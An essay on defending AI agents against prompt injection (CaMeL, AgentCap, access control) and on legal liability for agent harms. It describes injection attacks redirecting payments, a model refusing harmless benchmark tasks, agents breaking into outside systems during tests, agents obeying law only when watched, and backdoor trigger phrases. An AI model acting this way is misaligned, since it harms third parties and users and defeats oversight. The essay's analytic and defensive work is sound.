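| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 27.8 | 13.4 | 7.2 |

The task figures come from runs without attacks. Claude Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks, perhaps because the benchmark looked like an attack. On the 45 tasks without refusals, it completed 91.1% with no defense and 84.4% with either version of CaMeL.

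CaMeL stops attacks on models that would otherwise fall for them, but it also reduces the number of tasks they complete. GPT-4.1 completed fewer than half as many tasks with CaMeL as without it, while the drop was considerably smaller for the strongest models. Most of the failures occurred because the planning model had to plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that opens a file and finds it needs a second one can open that too, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if the planning model anticipated the need.

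CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's task success by 13 points and prevented no attacks, because none had worked on the undefended model. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune. The benchmark's attacks are fixed, and in a large public competition, attackers who adapted their attacks found some that worked on every leading model tested. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defenses under adaptive attack and found that CaMeL protected best overall but reduced task success the most on four of five models.

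Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran CaMeL without any policies, so their figures measure only the effect of separating planning from reading. In the Harlow example, the agents they tested would have kept the bank statements private but could still have sent $1,200 to the attacker. The payment rule would prevent that payment, and presumably some legitimate ones too.

CaMeL also has smaller drawbacks. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL ran significantly slower than simple filters. Garby, Gordon and Sands found that its tags can miss indirect influence. If a program chooses between two values depending on what an untrusted email contains, the interpreter may still mark the result as trusted.

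### AgentCap: a ticket for each action

Suresh and Gao's system, AgentCap, lets the model read before it decides what to do, and checks each action as the model proposes it. The agent sends the proposed call to a policy engine, along with a purpose chosen from a fixed list. If the call passes every check, the engine issues a signed ticket for that action. The ticket expires quickly and covers a limited number of calls. A separate gateway inspects the ticket before passing the call to the tool.

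Their sample banking policy allows a payment only for paying a bill or sending a payment, and only if the agent already has permission to look up the balance. The ticket lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. The recipient must also appear in a trusted source, such as the user's request. Suppose an AgentCap assistant read the Harlow invoice and proposed to pay the attacker. The engine records where each value came from, so it would find the attacker's account number only in the invoice and refuse the payment. If the bookkeeper had typed Harlow's number into the request, a payment to that number could go through.

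An agent can give part of its authority to another agent in the same session. Write *b* for the number of calls a ticket allows, *e* for its expiry time and *d* for how many more times agents may pass it on. A delegated ticket, with values *b′*, *e′* and *d′*, must cover the same action on the same resource and satisfy

*b′* ≤ *b*, *e′* ≤ *e* and *d′* < *d*.

The helper therefore never gets more than the agent that delegated to it, and because *d* always falls, every chain of delegation ends.

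AgentCap also gives each agent a trust score, which starts at 0.8. Each refusal cuts the score by 30%, so three in a row bring it to about 0.27, below the 0.3 at which the sample policy revokes everything. This limits an attacker's chances to probe for gaps, but it can also penalize an honest agent heavily. The sample policy requires a score of 0.8 for payments, and each normal action closes 1% of the gap between the current score and a perfect 1. An agent refused once at the start would drop to 0.56 and need 79 normal actions before it could pay anyone.

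Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo's 97 tasks and 949 attacked cases, with one agent holding all the tools. With GPT-5.4, the attack success rate fell from 33.2% to zero, while the task completion rate without attacks dropped 7.2 percentage points. With the older GPT-4o, the attack success rate fell from 45.6% to 5.1%, and task completion dropped 3.1 points. On InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 attacks, the success rate fell from 12.0% to zero with GPT-5.4 and from 23.2% to 8.6% with GPT-4o. Each check took less than 0.2 milliseconds.

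These drawbacks are smaller than CaMeL's, as one would expect if the model can still change its plan, although the two teams used different models and arrangements of agents. But Suresh and Gao wrote their policies from the benchmark's own descriptions of its tools and user tasks, so unlike a company, they knew in advance everything a legitimate user would ask for. They also ran each condition only once and didn't test adaptive attackers. Some of the successful attacks used an argument that no rule covered or a field that nobody had labeled. Others were meant only to make the model write something, which a check on tools can't prevent.

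### Finer permissions and rules nobody can waive

A ticket to use the calendar is still too broad if the agent only needs to see Tuesday. Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, built a system in which every permission combines a resource with an action, such as reading the calendar for October 15, 2026. Applications arrange their resources in a hierarchy, so permission for October includes each of its days. When an agent makes a request, AC4A takes the resources that the request needs and subtracts those that the user has granted. If the agent needs to read October 15 and 16 but may read only the 15th, the calculation is

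{15, 16} − {15} = {16},

and AC4A refuses because something remains. It repeats the check for each action, so permission to create an event on the 16th doesn't help the agent read that day.

Separate permissions for different actions can prevent mistakes as well as attacks. In an example from Sharma and Grossman, a user asks an agent to find room for a meeting, and the agent tries to make room by deleting other events. If the user has granted permission to read and create events but not to change them, the deletion fails. AC4A applies the same permissions to parts of web pages, so it is also useful for agents that work through a browser.

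Sharma and Grossman demonstrate AC4A with a tic-tac-toe game and a flight booking. They call access control "necessary but insufficient". An agent allowed to see only this week's calendar can still infer next week's meetings if an entry is marked as weekly. AC4A also depends on each application to state correctly which permissions a request needs.

In AC4A the user grants the permissions, whereas under mandatory access control an administrator sets rules that users and programs can't waive. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, apply this approach to agents in a system called SEAgent. SEAgent labels every agent, tool and database, tracks how information moves among them, and blocks a path or prompts the user about it according to the rules. In one scenario, guests can leave messages in a smart home, and the owner's agent can open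 the front door. A rule could block any path from a guest's message to the door. SEAgent stopped every attack in their benchmark tests and completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent.

Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation as any action outside the smallest set needed for the user's request. This expresses the principle of least privilege exactly, but they acknowledge that people usually don't know that set in advance. The labels and rules approximate it, and an agent can obey all of them while still doing something the user didn't need.

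### Two agents and one budget

Even correct permissions can fail in combination. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes two agents that share a budget of $100,000. Agent A may spend $45,000 and agent B may spend $60,000. If both check the budget at the same moment, before either has spent anything, each finds enough money and goes ahead. Together they spend $105,000, which is $5,000 over the budget.

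Database researchers call this failure write skew. Least privilege doesn't prevent it, because each agent holds only the permission its own purchase needs. The company could cap B at $55,000, but then B could never make its $60,000 purchase, even in a month when A buys nothing. AgentCap's limit on delegation, *b′* ≤ *b*, isn't enough by itself either. It compares one helper with the agent above it, so that agent could give two helpers its full allowance each.

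Sterling's solution is a single adjudicator that checks proposals one at a time against the whole budget. If A's proposal arrives first, the adjudicator approves it, finds $55,000 left and rejects B's. If B's arrives first, $40,000 remains and A has to wait. The total stays within the limit either way, but the order of arrival decides which purchase goes through, and it may not be the better one. Sterling proves that the adjudicator preserves every limit it is given, whatever the agents propose, even if an attacker controls them. The proof doesn't cover limits that somebody forgot to write down or wrote down wrongly, and it doesn't protect two companies that don't share an adjudicator.

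### Writing the rules and living with them

These systems all need good rules, which are difficult to write. Tymshare's conditions for letting a program open a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors", and Hardy recalled that each new exception weakened some program that had been secure. People also want different rules. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, consider a policy that lets an agent send passport details only to recognized airlines. This is too strict for a traveler who books through a small specialist agency and too loose for one who never wants to share a passport number.

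Software can catch some errors in the rules. When Suresh and Gao ran their policy checker on a set of customer-service rules, it found that no agent could ever get permission to delete a customer's record, because one rule required something that another prohibited. The checker can also detect when an agent could have access to private data and an outside communication channel at the same time. But it can't determine whether a consistent set of rules is what the company wanted. Writing the rules is most manageable for an agent with a narrow, repetitive job, such as paying invoices from known suppliers, and harder for a general assistant, which gets requests that nobody planned for.

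Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed systems that let users influence an agent's permissions. Some let people write rules in ordinary language, and others use a model to guess the right permissions from the request. These approaches are easier for the user, but a model that interprets the rules can misread them. Michael and Roesner assessed whether each system was easy to use, had precisely defined rules and enforced them without relying on a model's judgment. None of the 21 fully met all three criteria.

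An agent can fall back on asking the user, but earlier research on phones and computers found that people grant too many permissions when they face too many prompts. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that four relied on frequent prompts at least some of the time. ChatGPT's chat mode asked the user to approve every action that a permission setting covered, and the user could not approve actions in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, offered no permission settings for that browser. Some products could use a second model to review actions in the user's place, which saves the user effort but again depends on a model behaving well.

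Defenders of permission systems answer that good rules reduce the number of prompts, so people may actually read the ones they get. If an agent performs 20 actions a day and its rules cover 19 of them, the user gets one prompt a day instead of 20. This argument seems right for routine work, but less clearly so for shopping, because nearly every price comes from a seller's web page, which is untrusted text. A strict rule about amounts would stop almost every purchase, so Marla would need to set a spending cap or approve each order herself.

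The loss of flexibility is most serious for computer-use agents, which normally look at the screen after every click to decide what to do next. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the approach by having the planning model write a branch in advance for each situation the agent might meet. An attacker then can't add new steps, but a deceptive page can still cause the model that reads the screen to take the wrong branch, such as one that leads to a malicious website. More detailed plans handle more situations, but they also give an attacker more branches to choose from.

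Better planning models should reduce the loss of task success, and the October figures suggest they do. GPT-5.5 lost 13 points under CaMeL, while GPT-4.1 lost 40. But customers notice when an agent fails one more task in eight, and most of them may never be attacked. A company that doesn't have to pay for successful attacks therefore has a commercial reason to leave the protection out.

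## The view that liability will make companies restrain their agents

If a company has to pay for the damage its agent does, a control that annoys customers may still save it money. Many lawyers and officials would therefore let companies choose their own controls and have courts make them pay for any harm. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on September 15, 2026 that the surest route to safety is to hold AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate", as Wright reported in *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers* (2026).

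Liability leaves the choice of safeguards to the companies that use agents, which know most about their own circumstances. The company that pays Harlow Paper's invoices knows how many suppliers it has and how often they change banks. It can choose CaMeL, AgentCap or a phone call to the supplier before paying a new account, whereas a regulator would have to write one rule for thousands of companies. A company whose agent only summarizes meeting notes can avoid spending money on such safeguards. The sponsors of one American bill present this flexibility as an advantage. Their summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, says the bill doesn't prescribe particular steps for developers but makes them pay when an unsafe product causes harm.

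Lawsuits can also deal with harms that no rule-writer foresaw. Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee in September that the common law, which judges develop case by case, is "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

### What a company would spend on care

Economists describe the company's decision with a short formula. Let *x* be what it spends on care, *p*(*x*) the chance of harm after that spending, and *L* what it would have to pay if the harm occurred. The company picks the *x* that minimizes

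*x* + *p*(*x*)*L*.

Suppose an agent could cause $10 million of harm, and $50,000 of care would cut the chance from 2% to 1%. The company's expected costs are:

| | Without the care | With the care |
|---|---|---|
| Company able to pay $10 million | $200,000 | $50,000 + $100,000 = $150,000 |
| Company able to pay only $2 million | $40,000 | $50,000 + $20,000 = $70,000 |

The richer company takes the precaution and comes out $50,000 ahead. The poorer one doesn't, because it would go bankrupt after paying $2 million, so the precaution would reduce its expected payments by only $20,000. Potential victims would gain $100,000 from the precaution in either case. The precaution makes financial sense only for a company that could pay at least $5 million, because 1% of $5 million is $50,000, which is what the precaution costs.

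Economists call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay for the harm it causes. The problem is serious with agents because they let a small firm do a lot of damage. For example, five people with little money can run an agent that reads the email of 50,000 customers.

The formula also assumes that companies will take more care if they might have to pay damages, but evidence from medicine is discouraging. In 2020, Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies of malpractice law, most of which found no link between the risk of liability and the quality of care. Insurance may be part of the reason, since insurers pay most malpractice awards and a doctor's premium often depends little on that doctor's own record. A large AI company that paid its own damages might respond more strongly.

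### Agents without intentions

Many legal rules depend on what somebody intended, but software doesn't have intentions in the way people do. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) warn that this could protect the companies that use software from liability. They want courts to apply objective standards, which don't depend on anyone's actual state of mind, and to hold the people behind the software responsible.

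Courts already treat an injury as intended if a person or corporation knew that an act was substantially certain to injure someone else and went ahead anyway. Ayres and Balkin would similarly presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. In negligence cases, courts don't consider intention and instead compare the defendant's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. If a rule requires proof that a human acted recklessly, knowingly or on purpose, Ayres and Balkin would ask instead whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program behaved reasonably.

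Ayres and Balkin describe several ways to hold a human or a company responsible for an AI agent's conduct. A user can be responsible for what the agent does on the user's behalf, much as a principal is responsible for what a human agent does. A company can be responsible for training or supervising an agent carelessly, or for hosting a program that it should know is dangerous. They insist that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent.

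They also explain why intentions matter in law. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a man accused of making online threats had some awareness of how threatening they were, because people might otherwise censor themselves for fear of prosecution. Ayres and Balkin argue that an AI program has no such fear and no liberty that needs protecting.

This is convincing about the program itself, but its developer can still fear lawsuits and may make it refuse harmless requests. Ayres and Balkin rely on the flexibility of negligence law to avoid discouraging useful products. However, they also accept strict liability, under which a company pays even if it took care, as a possible objective standard. They don't settle which should apply to most agents, although the choice can greatly change what companies pay.

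In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) are more willing to treat an agent's conduct as intentional. They cite experiments in which agents kept pursuing goals and formed new strategies, and they propose factors that a court could weigh for each legal purpose.

### One break-in under four legal theories

Suppose a furniture shop asks its agent when a late shipment of chairs will arrive. The agent can't find the answer on the freight company's public website, so it breaks in through a flaw in the login page and corrupts the delivery schedule. The freight company loses $400,000. It has no contract with the shop or with the agent's developer, and nobody told the agent to break in. Something similar happened in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

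The freight company could sue in tort, the branch of law that deals with harm outside contracts. It has four main options:

| Theory | What the freight company must show | Likely defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A lack of reasonable care caused a foreseeable kind of harm | Shop, developer or both |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | An abnormally dangerous activity caused the harm | Whoever carried on the activity |
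| Product liability | The agent had a defective design or inadequate warnings | Developer |
| Vicarious liability | The agent was doing the shop's work | Shop |

A negligence claim is easiest to make when someone made an obvious mistake. TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear*, an opinion piece by an adviser at a security company, argues that giving an agent unnecessary access could be evidence of a breach of duty. Giving an agent only the access it needs, which engineers call least privilege, would then also be a legal precaution. But American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, so the freight company would have to persuade the court that corrupting its schedule counts as damage to property.

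The developer may reply that nobody could have predicted this particular break-in. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on negligence law and AI agents, argues that courts shouldn't excuse a developer merely because the path to the harm was novel or complex. That seems right for the freight company's case, because a developer can know that its agents sometimes break into systems even if it can't predict which login page will be next.

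Under strict liability, the freight company would not have to prove carelessness. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, compares advanced AI to dynamite and pet tigers. People who blast rock or keep a tiger must pay for the injuries that result, even if they took precautions, because these activities are uncommon and remain dangerous when people are careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposes applying similar reasoning to the development of the most advanced models. The comparison works less well for the shop, because using an agent to track a delivery is now ordinary.

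In negligence cases, judges often consider whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. By that test, the company in the earlier example would be negligent if it skipped the $50,000 precaution, which prevents $100,000 of expected harm. If it takes the precaution and the 1% chance comes up anyway, it owes nothing and the victim bears the loss. If the law changed to strict liability, the company would still have to pay.

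Strict liability therefore also affects whether a company uses an agent at all. If the agent earns $80,000 before any of these costs, then under negligence the company spends $50,000 on care and keeps $30,000, while strangers face $100,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability, the company would expect to lose $70,000, so it would have to find a better precaution or stop using the agent. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne suggests that if reasonable care can't eliminate the danger to third parties, companies must consider whether negligence is an adequate framework.

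There is a good argument against making a company pay for all the harm its agent does. The company rarely collects all the benefit, since some goes to customers and competitors, so full liability may lead it to abandon an agent that does more good than harm overall.

Product liability does not rely on the comparison with tigers. Ayres and Balkin compare a harmful model to a defectively designed product, for which courts weigh the design's risks against its usefulness. The freight company could argue that the developer should have trained the agent to stop at a login page. But Mukherjee and Chang (2026) point out in *Operational Agency* that the standard American summary of product law defines products mainly as "tangible personal property". The developer could therefore argue that its software is not a product.

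Vicarious liability normally makes employers pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. If an employee had broken into the freight company's system to find the chairs, the shop might have had to pay, although it could have argued that hacking was not part of the job. The freight company faces a further difficulty with an AI agent, because software is not a legal person and so can't commit a wrong for which an employer could be liable. Ayres and Balkin would solve this by analogy, but a judge would have to accept the analogy.

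### When a hacking law requires intent

The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization. It also lets some victims sue. In the freight company's case, no human intended the unauthorized access, and prosecutors can't charge the agent. Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

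This gap doesn't prevent a negligence claim, which requires no intent. But if the shop and the developer both took reasonable care, the freight company could have neither a hacking claim nor a negligence claim. Ohm told the senators that criminal law has a place but that its intent requirement could limit its use. He urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed amending the hacking statute instead. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would expose operators and developers to criminal penalties and civil suits. According to a Chinese-language news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable for failing to take reasonable safeguards if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.

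The freight company would have a much better case against the developer under this bill, because nearly every developer of an advanced model knows that the model can hack. The case would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. This resembles the negligence test, which is common in civil cases but controversial as a basis for prison. Murphy has said executives could face prison if their products cause damage. The shop would probably escape liability, since it only wanted to know when its chairs would arrive.

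### Whether the developer or the deployer should pay

Lawyers call the shop a deployer, meaning a business that uses someone else's model. Eastland reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026) that few precedents establish how deployers and developers should share the cost of harm. Each can blame the other because both shape the agent's behavior, the developer through training and the deployer through instructions and permissions.

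An economist would put the cost of a harm on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. Suppose 1,000 businesses use the same model, which sometimes breaks into systems when it can't find an answer. The developer could correct this in training for $200,000. If it doesn't, each business has to spend $5,000 on monitoring, or $5 million in total, so the developer should pay for break-ins. But if a business gave its agent an administrator's password that it didn't need, that business should pay, because it could have prevented the harm at almost no cost.

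Businesses could in theory settle this by contract, with the developer charging more to take on the risk. But a small shop usually has to accept the developer's standard terms, and the freight company never agreed to any terms. The AI LEAD Act, introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley in 2025, would stop companies from unreasonably limiting their liability by contract.

That bill puts most of the cost on developers. A deployer would be liable if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section summary, a deployer could also have to pay in place of a developer that was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, although it could then try to recover the money from the developer. This would help victims when the developer can't be made to pay, and would give a shop a reason to check a developer's finances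 before using its agent.

Dividing liability becomes more complicated when agents create other agents. Mukherjee and Chang describe a user who asks an agent, CreatorBot, for a report on market trends. CreatorBot launches several ScraperBots, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave a lawful instruction, the developer sold a general-purpose tool, and a court can't hold the bots liable. Mukherjee and Chang want courts to map how each person and program contributed, then examine the agent's goals, its ability to predict consequences and its safety features as evidence about the people who chose them. The map could help a judge, but only if someone kept records of what the agents did.

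### The law in December 2026

Legislators have adopted only some of these ideas:

| Measure | Main effect | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California Assembly Bill 316 | Defendants can't argue that an AI system caused the harm autonomously | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers of defective software pay without proof of fault | Due to apply from December 9, 2026 |
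| EU AI Liability Directive | Would have made fault easier to prove | European Commission announced its withdrawal in February 2025 |
| AI LEAD Act | Would apply product liability to AI systems across the US | Senate bill introduced on September 29, 2025 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Would extend the US hacking statute to operators and developers of agents | Senate bill announced in late September 2026 |
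| CLAIM Act | Would make developers pay for harm even if they took reasonable care | Draft House bill released in October 2026 |

California's law applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the AI system. It prevents the shop and the developer from simply blaming the agent, but the freight company must still prove its case, and the defendants can dispute what caused the harm or whether they could have foreseen it.

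The European directive establishes that software is a product. It will cover products that companies put on the market after December 9, and it lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect where the claimant shows that it is likely. But only individuals can claim, and only for harms such as injury, damaged property and lost personal data, so a freight company in Europe could not use the directive to claim for a lost week of business.

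The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have applied to fault-based suits, which national laws in Europe still govern. In some circumstances, it would have let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output.

The freight company would benefit most from the CLAIM Act, which Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts drafted. The act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). Critics oppose even the more moderate AI LEAD Act. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) predicted that this act would set back American AI and the economy.

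### Washington's preference for lawsuits

The US administration presents liability as an alternative to new safety rules. Eastland reports that Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argue that existing liability laws would be more effective. Bessent has also ruled out making the government a "liability shield" for AI companies, in the words of Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*. On October 9, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump had formed the previous month, ordered developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. Its statement named no penalties, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

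Five weeks later, the task force changed its approach. Its officials urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, so that companies would report serious incidents, as Eastland reports in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (2026). The advice covered action by agencies, not private lawsuits, but both give companies the same reason to hide harm, and that reason gets stronger as the amount they expect to pay rises.

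The Federal Trade Commission can already act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and in the fall it threatened AI companies with legal action over product safety. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The subpoenas can uncover evidence that a private victim would struggle to get, though they don't show that either company broke the law.

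American courts have more experience with chatbots than with agents. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT generated a false claim that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because Walters had not shown that the company was negligent. The same month, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character Technologies over the suicide of a teenager who had used its chatbot. The two rulings suggest that product liability claims may succeed where defamation claims fail, but neither case involved software that acts in other systems.

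A newer suit seeks a court order instead of damages. In November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, relying on California's laws against unfair business practices (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). If the nonprofits win, the court will restrain the companies before the feared harm occurs, which is closer to regulation than to making them pay afterward.

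### How insurance could help

Insurance can solve the problem of the judgment-proof company if the law requires it. If the company with $2 million had to carry $10 million of coverage, an insurer would charge it $200,000 without the precaution and $100,000 with it, ignoring overhead and profit. The company would spend $50,000 on the precaution to save $100,000 in premiums, just as the richer company would.

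This works only if the insurer can tell whether the company took the precaution. Otherwise, the insurer has to charge the same premium either way, and the company has no reason to spend the $50,000. Permission systems could help, because an insurer can inspect written policies and logs much more easily than a model's tendencies. Insurers might then require spending caps or separate approval for new payees, as they require sprinklers in a warehouse.

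Weil would require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). A developer whose model could hack a power company would need more coverage than one whose model could only manage a calendar.

However, insurers may not want to cover AI agents. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurers set premiums from records of past losses, and agents have a short history. Many agents can also fail at once, for example in a prompt injection attack, whereas fires rarely destroy many warehouses on the same day.

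### Hidden harm, slow courts and catastrophe

A victim has to discover the harm and prove who caused it. The freight company may never learn whose agent corrupted its schedule, and if it does, the shop and the developer hold most of the records. In the earlier example of a $10 million harm, the precaution was worth buying only if the company responsible expected to pay at least $5 million. If victims win less than half the time, even a rich company expects to pay less than that and skips the precaution.

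Incident reports would help liability work. Anthropic disclosed in October that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, argues that a shared factual record will make AI harms easier to deal with. But damages are of limited use in a case like the visa applications. The State Department processed none of them, so there was little harm to sue over, although the same behavior could do more harm next time.

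Delay weakens deterrence too. If a company discounts future costs by 10% a year, a $10 million judgment eight years away is worth about $4.7 million today, which is below the $5 million needed to justify the care. Courts can reduce this effect by adding interest, but interest won't make a closed company pay or deter an executive who expects to have left before the judgment.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too severe for anyone to compensate. He proposes adding punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, when a smaller accident reveals the same danger.

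Suppose that using a model carries a 1% chance of a $1 million accident and a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $10,000 from the accident and $1 million from the catastrophe. A company that could never pay for the catastrophe would ignore nearly all of that $1 million. To make the company account for all of it, a court would have to add $100 million in punitive damages after the accident, because the accident has only a 1% chance of happening.

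The court would need an estimate of the catastrophe's likelihood, and experts disagree enormously about such estimates. An award of 100 times the victim's loss could also be unconstitutional, because the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten times the loss or more would be valid. Weil accepts in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his argument, that current law falls short, partly because victims must prove negligence.

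Weil nevertheless argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability should be the main way of governing advanced AI. He was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulators act. His proposal is most persuasive for dangers that cause small accidents before large ones, since each accident gives a court a chance to make the company pay. If the first serious failure is a catastrophe, no court will have had a chance to do so beforehand.

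## The view that agents themselves should be bound by law and loyalty

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), a *Fordham Law Review* article, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues want developers to build AI agents that refuse to break the law, at least in government and other high-stakes work, even when the person in charge orders them to. One of their main reasons is that lawsuits work badly against governments, because immunity rules often protect the state and its officials from having to pay. Desai and Riedl would also train agents to be loyal to their users and to disclose that they are acting for someone else.

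Unlike a credit limit, which works only at the bank, a trained habit could restrain an agent wherever it runs, including on its user's own computer or inside a government office, where no outside company checks requests.

### Henchmen and law-following agents

O'Keefe and his co-authors use the term *AI henchman* for an agent that is loyal to its principal and obeys the law only when that helps the principal. It would resemble a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit because a traffic stop could expose the drugs. A law-following agent is also loyal but refuses illegal orders, even if nobody would find out. The distinction comes from legal philosophy. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. described a "bad man" who studies the law only to predict what will happen to him, while H. L. A. Hart described people who accept legal rules as a guide to their own conduct.

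In one of the article's scenarios, set in 2032, a president who is losing an election orders military AI agents to kill the rival candidate. The agents hack the candidate's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. Human soldiers would have a legal duty to refuse such an order and could go to prison for obeying it. The threat of prison would not deter an AI henchman, so replacing soldiers and officials with AI henchmen would remove an important safeguard against tyranny.

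In one example, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to withhold a prisoner's medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden under federal civil rights law. If an AI agent running the prison does the same thing, he can't sue the agent because the law doesn't recognize it as a person, and the state may be immune.

The proposal in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) is narrower than the title suggests. Agents would have to obey core parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law, but not every minor regulation, and they could take some legal risks. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan insist on this only for agents that exercise the government's most coercive powers, such as surveillance, prosecution and imprisonment. They take no firm position on banning private use of agents that would break the law for their users,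 where lawsuits and the police may be enough.

Supporters of this view prefer law to a developer's own ethics partly because laws pass through legislatures and courts, which gives them more legitimacy. In 2024, Google's image generator produced racially diverse German soldiers from 1943, and critics accused the company of imposing its politics on users. But plenty of harmful conduct is legal. A law-following agent could still have bought Marla's $400 book, since overpaying breaks no law.

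### Duties without rights

Strictly speaking, an AI agent can't break the law today, because the law imposes duties only on persons. *Law-Following AI* proposes making agents *legal actors*, which have legal duties but not necessarily any rights. The law already separates rights from duties in the case of babies, who have rights but hardly any duties. O'Keefe and his co-authors answer the objection that software is only a tool by imagining a knife that can tell when someone is about to use it for murder and can retract its blade. We blame the stabber and not an ordinary knife, but they argue that it would be reasonable to require this knife to retract its blade.

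For crimes that require intent or knowledge, a court could infer something similar to these from the agent's instructions and written reasoning. Lawmakers could also drop that requirement when they write rules for agents. For example, an agent would comply with a law against deceptive business practices if it never made false statements to obtain someone's property, regardless of what it "knew".

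Since nobody can punish the agent, its duty would work mainly as a standard for the people who build and use it. The article compares this with corporate law. States grant charters only to companies with lawful purposes, and courts can dissolve a company that repeatedly breaks the law. Similarly, a government department would have to show that an agent follows the law before using it. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress make this a condition of funding and specify the test.

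Passing such a test would prove less than it might seem. If an agent's true rate of lawbreaking is *r*, the chance of seeing no violations in *n* independent trials is

(1 − *r*)^*n*.

With *r* = 0.3% and *n* = 1,000, that chance is about 5%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, a perfect score in 1,000 trials can't rule out that the agent breaks the law in about three of every 1,000 tempting situations. The calculation also assumes the agent behaves the same way at work as in the test. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan worry that an agent might follow the law only when someone is watching, or that a developer might install a backdoor, such as a secret phrase that switches off its legal limits.

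### What agents do when the law costs $2,400

Some recent experiments measured how often models follow legal rules. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested twelve models as "Penny", a purchasing bot in a simulated company's Slack workspace. They told Penny to watch costs and delivery times, then asked it to choose a toner cartridge supplier. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800 and delivered in two days. The cheapest with an environmental certificate charged $5,200 and took seven days. In the clearest version, they told Penny in the prompt that a state regulation required certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000.

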